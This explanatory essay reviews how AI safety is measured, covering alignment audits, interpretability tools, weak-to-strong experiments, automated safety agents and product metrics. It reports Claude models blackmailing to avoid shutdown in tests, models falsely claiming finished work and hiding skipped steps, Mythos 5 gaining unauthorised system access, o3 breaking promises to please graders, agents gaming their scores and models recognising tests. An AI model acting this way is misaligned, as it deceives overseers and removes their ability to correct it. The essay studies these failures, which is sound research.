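Leike was most impressed by how little it took to nearly eliminate behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic added some training data aimed at such behaviour, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate was essentially zero. He also considered whether the models were just getting better at recognising tests. When his colleagues removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, it became less suspicious and also behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, one would have expected it to behave worse.

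From this he concludes that people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, and he thinks such a model is in sight. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving the score will mean optimising for a test they can't inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks where even experts struggle to judge the answer, and made little progress.

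The strongest reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes working with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making it clear. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run some further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. If he asked such a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not.

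Greenblatt doesn't think these everyday failings come from a secret plan, but he had expected much better after reading Anthropic's system cards. He suspects the gap is partly because he uses the models unusually, and partly because Anthropic has overfitted to its own metrics, meaning that it has improved the models on what it measures more than on what it cares about. Leike writes that the audit has been useful in guiding Anthropic's alignment work, which makes overfitting more plausible because the audit score is then no longer an independent check on progress.

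Greenblatt's evidence is one person's experience, with no count of how often things went wrong. He also thought it about 70% likely that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year. Anthropic's audit now scores how often models falsely claim to have finished a task, and Mythos 5.1 did better on this than earlier models. But an AI judge gives that score, and Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were easy to fool. Runs in which a model cheated and exaggerated achieved less but often looked better to the reviewer, so another audit with a different AI judge would not settle the disagreement.

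Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The company found Mythos 5's conduct the most worrying, and wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

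The audit had put these models in roughly the right order, with Mythos 5 behind the other two, but it had not shown that even the best of them would do serious harm in nearly a third of attempts at a task nobody had thought to include. Mythos 5 was also the judge in the September audit. METR has also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Models' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition appeared to influence what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

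The audit is quick to repeat once the scenarios exist, so a company can run it on every release. People still have to write the scenarios, define misconduct and decide how much of it is acceptable. When Anthropic released Petri, it called turning behaviour into numbers "inherently reductive" and invited others to improve its metrics.

### Giving interpretability a practical job

Interpretability researchers hope to find problems by looking inside a model instead of watching what it does. For several years, one of their favourite tools was the sparse autoencoder. While a language model is working, its internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, $x$, that means nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions $d_i$, each of which ideally corresponds to a concept such as "legal language" or "this is a trick question", and rebuilds the state from a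 few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is active, and $b$ is a constant. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises a bad copy of the original state. The second penalises using too many concepts at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The quality of the copy is a convenient score because researchers can always measure it. But a dictionary could produce a good copy without containing the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using artificial data made from chosen concepts so that the correct contents of the dictionary were known. Three of the four leading designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but recovered only 7% to 9% of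 the true concepts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already grown suspicious of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after testing them on a practical task. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) compared them with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. A linear probe is a very simple detector that multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The researchers expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training examples. On jailbreaks that were not in the training data, the probes were nearly perfect and the SAEs did worse.

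The DeepMind team then put less work into basic research on sparse autoencoders, a clear case of a measured result changing how a safety team spends its time. Two of its members also helped to write a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It found that simple methods could get similar results on tasks where sparse autoencoders had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The paper recommends testing interpretability methods on practical tasks against strong competing methods. The DeepMind team later argued for judging interpretability in general by its usefulness, because researchers could otherwise spend years making more accurate copies of a model's internal activity without being able to do anything new with them.

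A method's usefulness depends on the task someone chooses for it, though. A linear probe learns from labelled examples, so it can only detect things that people already know how to label. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains most of sparse autoencoders' bad results, and that the method may be poor at acting on known concepts but is especially good at discovering unknown ones. The interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso likewise argues, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, that his colleagues have overreacted.

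An auditing exercise is a fair test of this defence, because the investigator doesn't know what it is looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave their agent little benefit on any type of model. They did raise its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 on one easy type, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. In another case, the autoencoder picked out concepts related to the format of programming contests. This was a good clue that the model cheated on programming tests, but the agent didn't follow it up. A more skilled investigator might have done so, and the defence now depends on somebody showing that.

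### Building an experiment for one question

Some questions need their own experiment. A model that is always honest in training, where graders reward honesty, may be aiming for honesty itself or for the reward. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so an audit that only scores behaviour can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does so by changing what the model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

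The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, could have put the new belief in the model's instructions. But the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test. So they wrote thousands of fake memos, news articles and style guides, and trained the model on those. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy breaks a promise in order to finish, the measure is

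$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants completion}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants honesty})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive score means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative score means that it sides with the company's leadership. A score near 0 means that neither has more influence than the other.

The researchers had to set the two authorities against each other. In earlier trials, they described only one authority at a time, and the models guessed that the others would agree with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned of a fictional EU law on coding style and concluded that the leadership must support it.

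In the main experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its work. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | $\Delta$ |
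|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the grader rewarded completion, the odds of a broken promise were roughly twice as high for the early version and nearly 70 times as high for the late version. The late version already broke its promise about as often before it saw the fake documents, so they had not taught it to lie. The belief that graders reward honesty made it stop. A safety team that saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model was trustworthy.

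A larger experiment used coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where the model had no obvious reason to side with anyone. The researchers separately trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, 144 in all, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

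To check the method, Højmark and colleagues again used planted flaws. They trained three models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. It had trouble with the model trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one measure of coding style, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model, but only from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood's staff already had the impression that the first model had learned to cheat more thoroughly.

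This is good evidence that one training run made one family of models more inclined to please their graders, at least on short programming tasks. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is in the models OpenAI releases, which also have safety training. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If it found nothing in a new model, that could mean either that the model lacks the tendency or that the documents were flawed. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on o3 without OpenAI's help, because only OpenAI has the unfinished versions.

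### Judging work that has no product

Funders often have to judge research long before anyone could test it experimentally. Manifund, a non-profit, gives budgets to people whose judgement it trusts, called regrantors, who choose what to support. It reports 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,400 per grant, but these figures don't measure what the projects achieved.

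Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* examines what some of the grants achieved. One success it describes is a grant for developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. The reviewer admits being "not well placed" to judge whether the research will succeed, and relies instead on the project's backing from four regrantors, endorsements from two respected researchers, and the team's relevant experience. The reviewer also praises the grant for coming early, which gave the team time to work and sent a signal to other funders.

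All of this is reasonable if someone has to decide quickly, but it mostly shows that the grant was a sensible bet, which was already known when Manifund made it. Later funding isn't independent evidence if the later funders were following Manifund's signal. A better answer would have to wait until the research either produced something others could use or clearly failed to, which can take years.

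Some researchers survey experts about the field as a whole. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that alignment researchers generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, and that they thought existing projects left many plausible approaches unexplored. The respondents were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues would find promising, and AE Studio takes this as a sign that their picture of the field is well calibrated. The result shows that they know each other's opinions, but those opinions could still be wrong, and nobody can check them against the outcome until alignment has either succeeded or failed.

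Individual estimates can also change a lot in a short time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. That cuts the odds by a factor of between 8 and 19, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Transformer reports that he found current models better aligned than he had expected; a few years without a catastrophe could not justify so large a change. His impression of the models must come largely from watching how they behave, in tests or in use, and behavioural tests failed to give warning about Mythos 5.

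An estimate is more useful when it is split into parts, because other researchers can dispute each part separately and say what evidence would change it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, considers the dangers one at a time in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks it increasingly unlikely that a model will become misaligned just from learning to predict text. He had earlier estimated a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from reinforcement learning on long tasks that reward a model for gaining influence over the world.

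Hubinger, Leike and Greenblatt disagree about a lot, but Transformer quotes all three as saying that the hardest part will be dealing with systems far more capable than people. Nobody has yet been able to audit such a system.

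## What happens when a safety problem becomes a score?

Nobody can yet practise supervising an AI system far more capable than people, but researchers can simulate the problem with two ordinary models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced a setup in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor and a strong model for the superhuman AI. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong, and the strong model trains on those labels. The strong model might just learn to copy the mistakes. But if it can already partly do the task, even bad labels may be enough to indicate which task is intended, and it may end up performing better than the weak model.

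### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues scored the outcome with a measure they called performance gap recovered (PGR). It needs three results on the same test: the weak teacher's, the strong student's after learning from that teacher, and a ceiling, which is the strong model's result after training on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

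$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that is right 79.4% of the time has recovered 19.4 points, so its PGR is 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

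PGR doesn't show how big the gap was. With a gap of 20 points, half a point of luck on the test changes the PGR by only 0.025. If the teacher had been right 78% of the time, the gap would have been 2 points, and the same half point would have changed the PGR by 0.25.

In 2023, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task that matters more in practice because companies use such predictions to train their products.

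Burns and colleagues list some ways in which the experiment may be too easy. A superhuman AI will probably be very good at imitating people, including their mistakes, whereas GPT-4's training did little to teach it how a weaker model goes wrong. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing, so it had already seen human-level answers to most of the questions. A more basic problem is that nobody will be able to calculate PGR in the situation it is supposed to help with, because the ceiling requires correct labels, which nobody will have for work that no person can check.

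For today's models the labels do exist, so a program can calculate the PGR of any proposed method without asking an expert. That makes weak-to-strong supervision an outcome-gradable problem, meaning that a computer can score its solutions automatically. Most alignment problems are not outcome-gradable. Those that are can be given to AI agents, which can try one idea after another without waiting for a person to judge each result.

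### Nine agents and one number

Anthropic tried this in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small models with downloadable weights, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters, as the student. The main task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, the task that had gone badly in 2023. The researchers also built two datasets on which the models had to judge whether a maths solution or a piece of code was correct.

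Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then they started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, a vague suggestion about where to begin, a forum for sharing results with the others, and access to a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. With no further instructions, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five more days, after 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

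This result is impressive, but the comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents had. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and keep the best-scoring one, so some of the 0.97 is probably luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test set more like practice material.

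A better test is whether the agents' ideas work on other tasks. The researchers tried two of them on the maths and coding datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

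The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train Anthropic's products. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' "most effective method", but according to the research write-up, they tested a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78. So the trial doesn't show that the 0.97 method would fail in production, and there is no evidence that it would succeed. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, because they only asked Sonnet to choose between two answers by giving one letter.

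The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not intended, including some that ignored the weak teacher altogether. The researchers had predicted none of these methods and disqualified the entries that used them. When they patched the set-up, the agents found new ways to raise their scores, which suggests that Goodhart's law applies even when nobody is paid for a high score.

### Ten safety gaps

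PGR measures how well one model learns from another, so a high score does not by itself make any model safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train bad behaviour out of a model, which is closer to actual safety work. They chose ten kinds of failure that already had public benchmarks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced that failure.

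Anthropic calls the resulting score the share of the "safety gap" closed. On each benchmark $b$, it is

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training and 1 is a perfect score. The formula has the same shape as PGR but a stricter ceiling, because perfection may be out of reach for a small model however anyone trains it.

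Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers). If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark gets zero overall. This is a sensible way to stop agents from putting all their effort into the easiest benchmark.

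| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | says things it knows are false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in its material | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
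| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert steps for an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These percentages measure how much of the gap to 100% safe answers was closed, not how often a model still misbehaves. A model that improves from 90% safe answers to 95% has closed half the gap, as has one that improves from 20% to 60%, but the first still gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and the second 40%. The rows also involve different benchmarks and five different models, all small, so they do not show that reward hacking is nearly solved and sycophancy is not.

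The study's design addresses several problems that make safety benchmarks misleading. It compares the same model before and after training, which largely rules out general capability as the explanation. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also hid one further benchmark for each failure from them, and the top-scoring method improved on the baseline in all ten cases. The methods they selected for further testing also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison on Petri.

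The check for lost capability is less strict. The researchers rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. The check could miss modest losses in these areas and any loss in others, such as programming. The researchers later removed "Reliably" from the paper's title, which is now *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and revised the abstract to describe the methods as "largely preserving" capability rather than preserving it.

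For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the first figure averages the winners of several long searches, while the second averages every human proposal. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. The people also could not see a score and try again, whereas each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues make both of these last points and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

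A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, for breaking the rules, and none of them became a reported result. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have missed rule-breaking that the agents would not have recognised either.

The test most relevant to Anthropic's products used an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment-related training but not yet most of the usual process. The researchers gave this version to Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model (156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

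The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Two published training recipes for older open models used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million, or about 125 and 580 times as many. (Anthropic's post also calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure, but doesn't explain what it is counting.)

The 65% is a score on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it does not show that 60 hours of Sonnet 5's time can replace nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work. Training aimed at the ten failures may do nearly as well on them as Anthropic's normal training, but the normal training has to cover far more, including political bias, which the study did not measure. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning that Opus 4.8 would need before it became a product.

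### Does the bottleneck move to evaluation?

Wen and colleagues conclude from the April experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their own difficulties support this. They built three datasets and took care to remove patterns that an agent could exploit, but found only the chat dataset safe enough for agents to optimise against. On the other two, agents found various ways to score well without solving the problem.

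The August study supports this. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so people had to find several benchmarks for each failure, check that they worked, and hold another one back. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

If agents could also design good evaluations, this bottleneck would not last long. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta by asking an agent to build benchmarks for AI research skills. Working alone, it produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which made it almost useless for finding the model's weaknesses. When the researchers gave the agent a one-sentence description of a subject, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on judging whether a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's objection, and 90.7 on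 avoiding research ideas that others have already tried and abandoned. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, the scores fell to 65.9 and 84.4.

An AI reviewer identified some of the reasons for the agent's poor results. In one draft, supposedly neutral files revealed the answers. In another, the task was to find programming errors so well known that the models had probably memorised them. People still seem to contribute a lot here, although the figure for unaided work comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject. These benchmarks do not measure safety, and even a very hard benchmark can measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues expect the need for human help to change as models improve.

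Agents can mostly handle ideas and experiments only when a problem has a score, although the claim about the bottleneck implies that they can do so in general. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

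The agents had done all the engineering without help. But they tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, presented the weak negative results as findings, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. They used less than half of their budgets, even though AI reviewers kept telling them that the papers weren't good enough. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the 28 researchers' ideas in the August study, so the difference lies largely in the kind of problem. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that evaluation design is the only obstacle.

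Others doubt that the bottleneck has moved. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the hard part of alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) notes that designing benchmarks and other measures is already often the hardest part of experimental alignment research. He groups it with conceptual work, partly because he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of the experimental work without automating this part. On this view, agents have removed a smaller obstacle and made the larger one easier to see. This fits the evidence better, because when the agents took over in April, people had already done a lot of the alignment research by choosing the problem, the score, the models and the data.

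### Which problems automation favours

Wen and colleagues hope that automation will give researchers more time for vaguer problems. They write that every hour spent on a well-specified problem takes time from the riskier bets that most need human judgement. In a November forum post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes the same case. The post suggests that people could concentrate on imagining threats, inventing new metrics and interpreting surprises, and asks the field to build many more safety tasks with scores.

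Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, not counting the chips on which it ran experiments. At those rates, $15,000 buys a manager 100 hours of a researcher's time or 3,750 hours of an agent's. She could give all the scorable work to agents and let her staff think about something harder. But she might instead put more money into scorable work, because $15,000 spent on a benchmark now reliably produces a rising graph, while 100 hours of somebody thinking about unknown failures may produce nothing she can show anyone. Lower prices will reduce scorable work's share of the budget only if people don't respond by buying much more of it.

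Some signs of the second response have already appeared. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks for them existed. By October, *ReSI* (2026) had extended the approach to a loop in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own safety training, and each update is accepted or rejected based on a fixed set of measures. These are reasonable choices for early experiments, and a few papers cannot show how a whole company divides its time. Neither of Anthropic's studies reports what its researchers did with the hours they saved, and we would need to know that to judge the hope.

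The concern would matter less if progress on scored problems eventually made the others easier, as Anthropic hopes it will. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, the company could use it to train models on tasks that people judge badly, such as planning a research project. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of the field, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He thinks that automating this part could help a great deal with automating the rest. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike suggests making up for a lack of good research taste by letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

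In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) question whether anyone could tell that this had worked. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, a person can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is consistently wrong. A company might train a model on crisp tasks and hope that the skill carries over to these, but to find out, it would have to evaluate the fuzzy work, which it can't do.

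One such task is combining results into a verdict on whether a new model is safe. Suppose that agents produce ten studies, and that each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Someone who started at even odds and treated the studies as independent would double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and be 99.9% sure that the model was safe. If the studies all relied on one assumption, so that they were all right or all wrong together, the correct odds would be only 2 to 1, or 67%. Copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce studies much faster than people can check them for shared assumptions. Replicating a finding many times, as Leike proposes, would not help if every replication contained the same error.

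Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to do more damage once agents start to write the metrics. In April, people defined PGR and agents optimised it. If an agent proposes a flawed measure and its human reviewers miss the flaw, every later agent that optimises that measure will build on the flaw. Automating evaluation design would remove the bottleneck, but it would also remove one of the few stages at which a person still has to think about what the score means.

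Capabilities research has less of this problem, since its results usually show up in a benchmark or a product. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate because developers can ultimately check capabilities against revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Carlsmith replies that this is very possible. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by Charlie Griffin of AISI, adds that alignment may have few tasks on which researchers can safely let an AI act and see what happens. For example, nobody should release a powerful AI system to find out whether it will try to take control.

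Even safe experiments may be too slow for this kind of search. In the August study, each method needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so five agents could make roughly 150 attempts in two days. Chen and colleagues expect some of the more serious failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took two days, the same five agents could make only five attempts in that time.

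## How do the measures for product and safety teams differ?

A product team at an AI company can often find out by the next day whether a change has attracted users. Companies also publish their user totals. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a month later that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures are not comparable, because someone who opens an app once in October counts as a user for the whole month but for only one of its weeks. Gemini's weekly total is therefore probably well below a billion. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *AI’s metrics question*, observes that everyone picks the metric that makes them look best. When smartphones were new, Apple cited the number of apps in its store, while Google cited the number of Android phones ever activated.

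The figures for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, vary even more with the choice of metric. SpaceX, which has bought xAI, reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok features at the end of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*, 2026). In *Grok Bot is growing fast*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Grok Bot has 800,000 paid weekly users and that Musk considers the cost of serving them unsustainably high compared with the revenue.

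Product measures are also proxies, and some make results look better than they are. But a company has several of them, and its accounts will eventually show if its users aren't bringing in money. Safety teams have no equally reliable check on their measures.

### Speed, noise and audience

The typical measures differ roughly as follows, although the work of the three kinds of team overlaps.

| | Product | Capabilities | Safety |
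|---|---|---|---|
| What the team counts | Users, time spent, revenue, costs | Perplexity, benchmark scores, speed | Refusals, audit scores, incidents, expert opinions |
| When the number arrives | Within hours or days | During training or soon after | Within hours for a test, perhaps never for a rare harm |
| How noisy it is | Hardly at all, with millions of users | Moderately, and models sometimes cheat | Very, for rare or unfamiliar failures |
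| Who sees it | Executives, investors, journalists | Researchers, customers, rivals | Safety staff, whoever approves the release, readers of system cards |

The difference in noise is larger than it looks. Suppose a product team runs an A/B test, a trial in which some users get a new version and others the old one. (OpenAI had encouraging results from such tests when it released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.) Each group has a million people, and about half of them normally come back the next day. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

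$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.07 \text{ percentage points}$$

A rise from 50% to 50.3% is more than four times that, so the team can be confident within a day that the change had an effect.

Suppose a safety team hopes it has halved a dangerous behaviour that used to occur in one session in 10,000. An audit of 4,100 sessions, about the size of Anthropic's, would find no cases 66% of the time before the fix and 81% of the time after it, so the most likely result is zero both times. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, the team would need about 470,000 sessions before the fix and as many after it. Real users easily hold that many conversations, but somebody would have to find the few dozen in which the behaviour occurred.

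Capabilities teams are somewhere in between, since customers soon notice when a high benchmark score was misleading.

### A target measured in seconds

Some product measures count harmful use as success. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in a February 2026 Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that Musk repeatedly championed a new metric called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI. It measured how long people spent talking to Grok. Under this metric, ten minutes spent persuading the chatbot to do something illegal counts the same as ten minutes of homework help.

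Musk's social network, X, had already published a similar figure. Fortune (2024) found it hard to compare with Instagram or TikTok, which did not use it, and asked whether X was adding up the time of all its users. That is a fair complaint from an outsider, but it matters less inside a company, where managers mainly want to know whether the figure has risen since last week.

In mid-2025, xAI released a sexualised AI companion called Ani. The Post obtained the instructions for Ani and other companions, which told them to use emotion to hold people's attention. One companion was to bring up a fun question or random story if the conversation stalled. The company also relaxed rules that had required staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's training data.

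Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A June 2025 post on X about Grok undressing photos of real women got more than 27 million views. At xAI, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of the year, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. In December, the company built Grok's image editing tools into X despite the warnings. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

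The warnings came before most of the harm but included no figures, which outsiders produced only afterwards. Meanwhile, average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, so January would have looked very good to anyone who tracked only growth.

Siddiqui and colleagues rely partly on anonymous former employees, and neither Musk nor xAI responded to their questions. There is good evidence that xAI designed the companions to keep people talking, because the instructions explicitly include that goal. It is less clear how much the metric contributed to the image scandal. Musk had wanted Grok to be edgy from the start, and might have made the same decisions with a different target. Some of the new downloads probably came from publicity about the scandal. xAI began recruiting more safety staff only after the scandal, when regulators were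 already investigating.

### How companies judge safety staff

The Post's article describes one of the new safety jobs at xAI, which is to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. It does not report how xAI assessed its safety team's performance, or whether anyone's pay depended on that assessment.

A manager can at least measure how often a spam detector is wrong. When judging the work of someone who studies whether models have hidden aims, the manager may have only papers, finished tools and colleagues' opinions to rely on.

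A safety researcher's pay can also depend on product success even if nobody sets her a product target. If she owns shares in her company, she gains money when user growth raises its value, and she may lose money if her findings delay a popular product.

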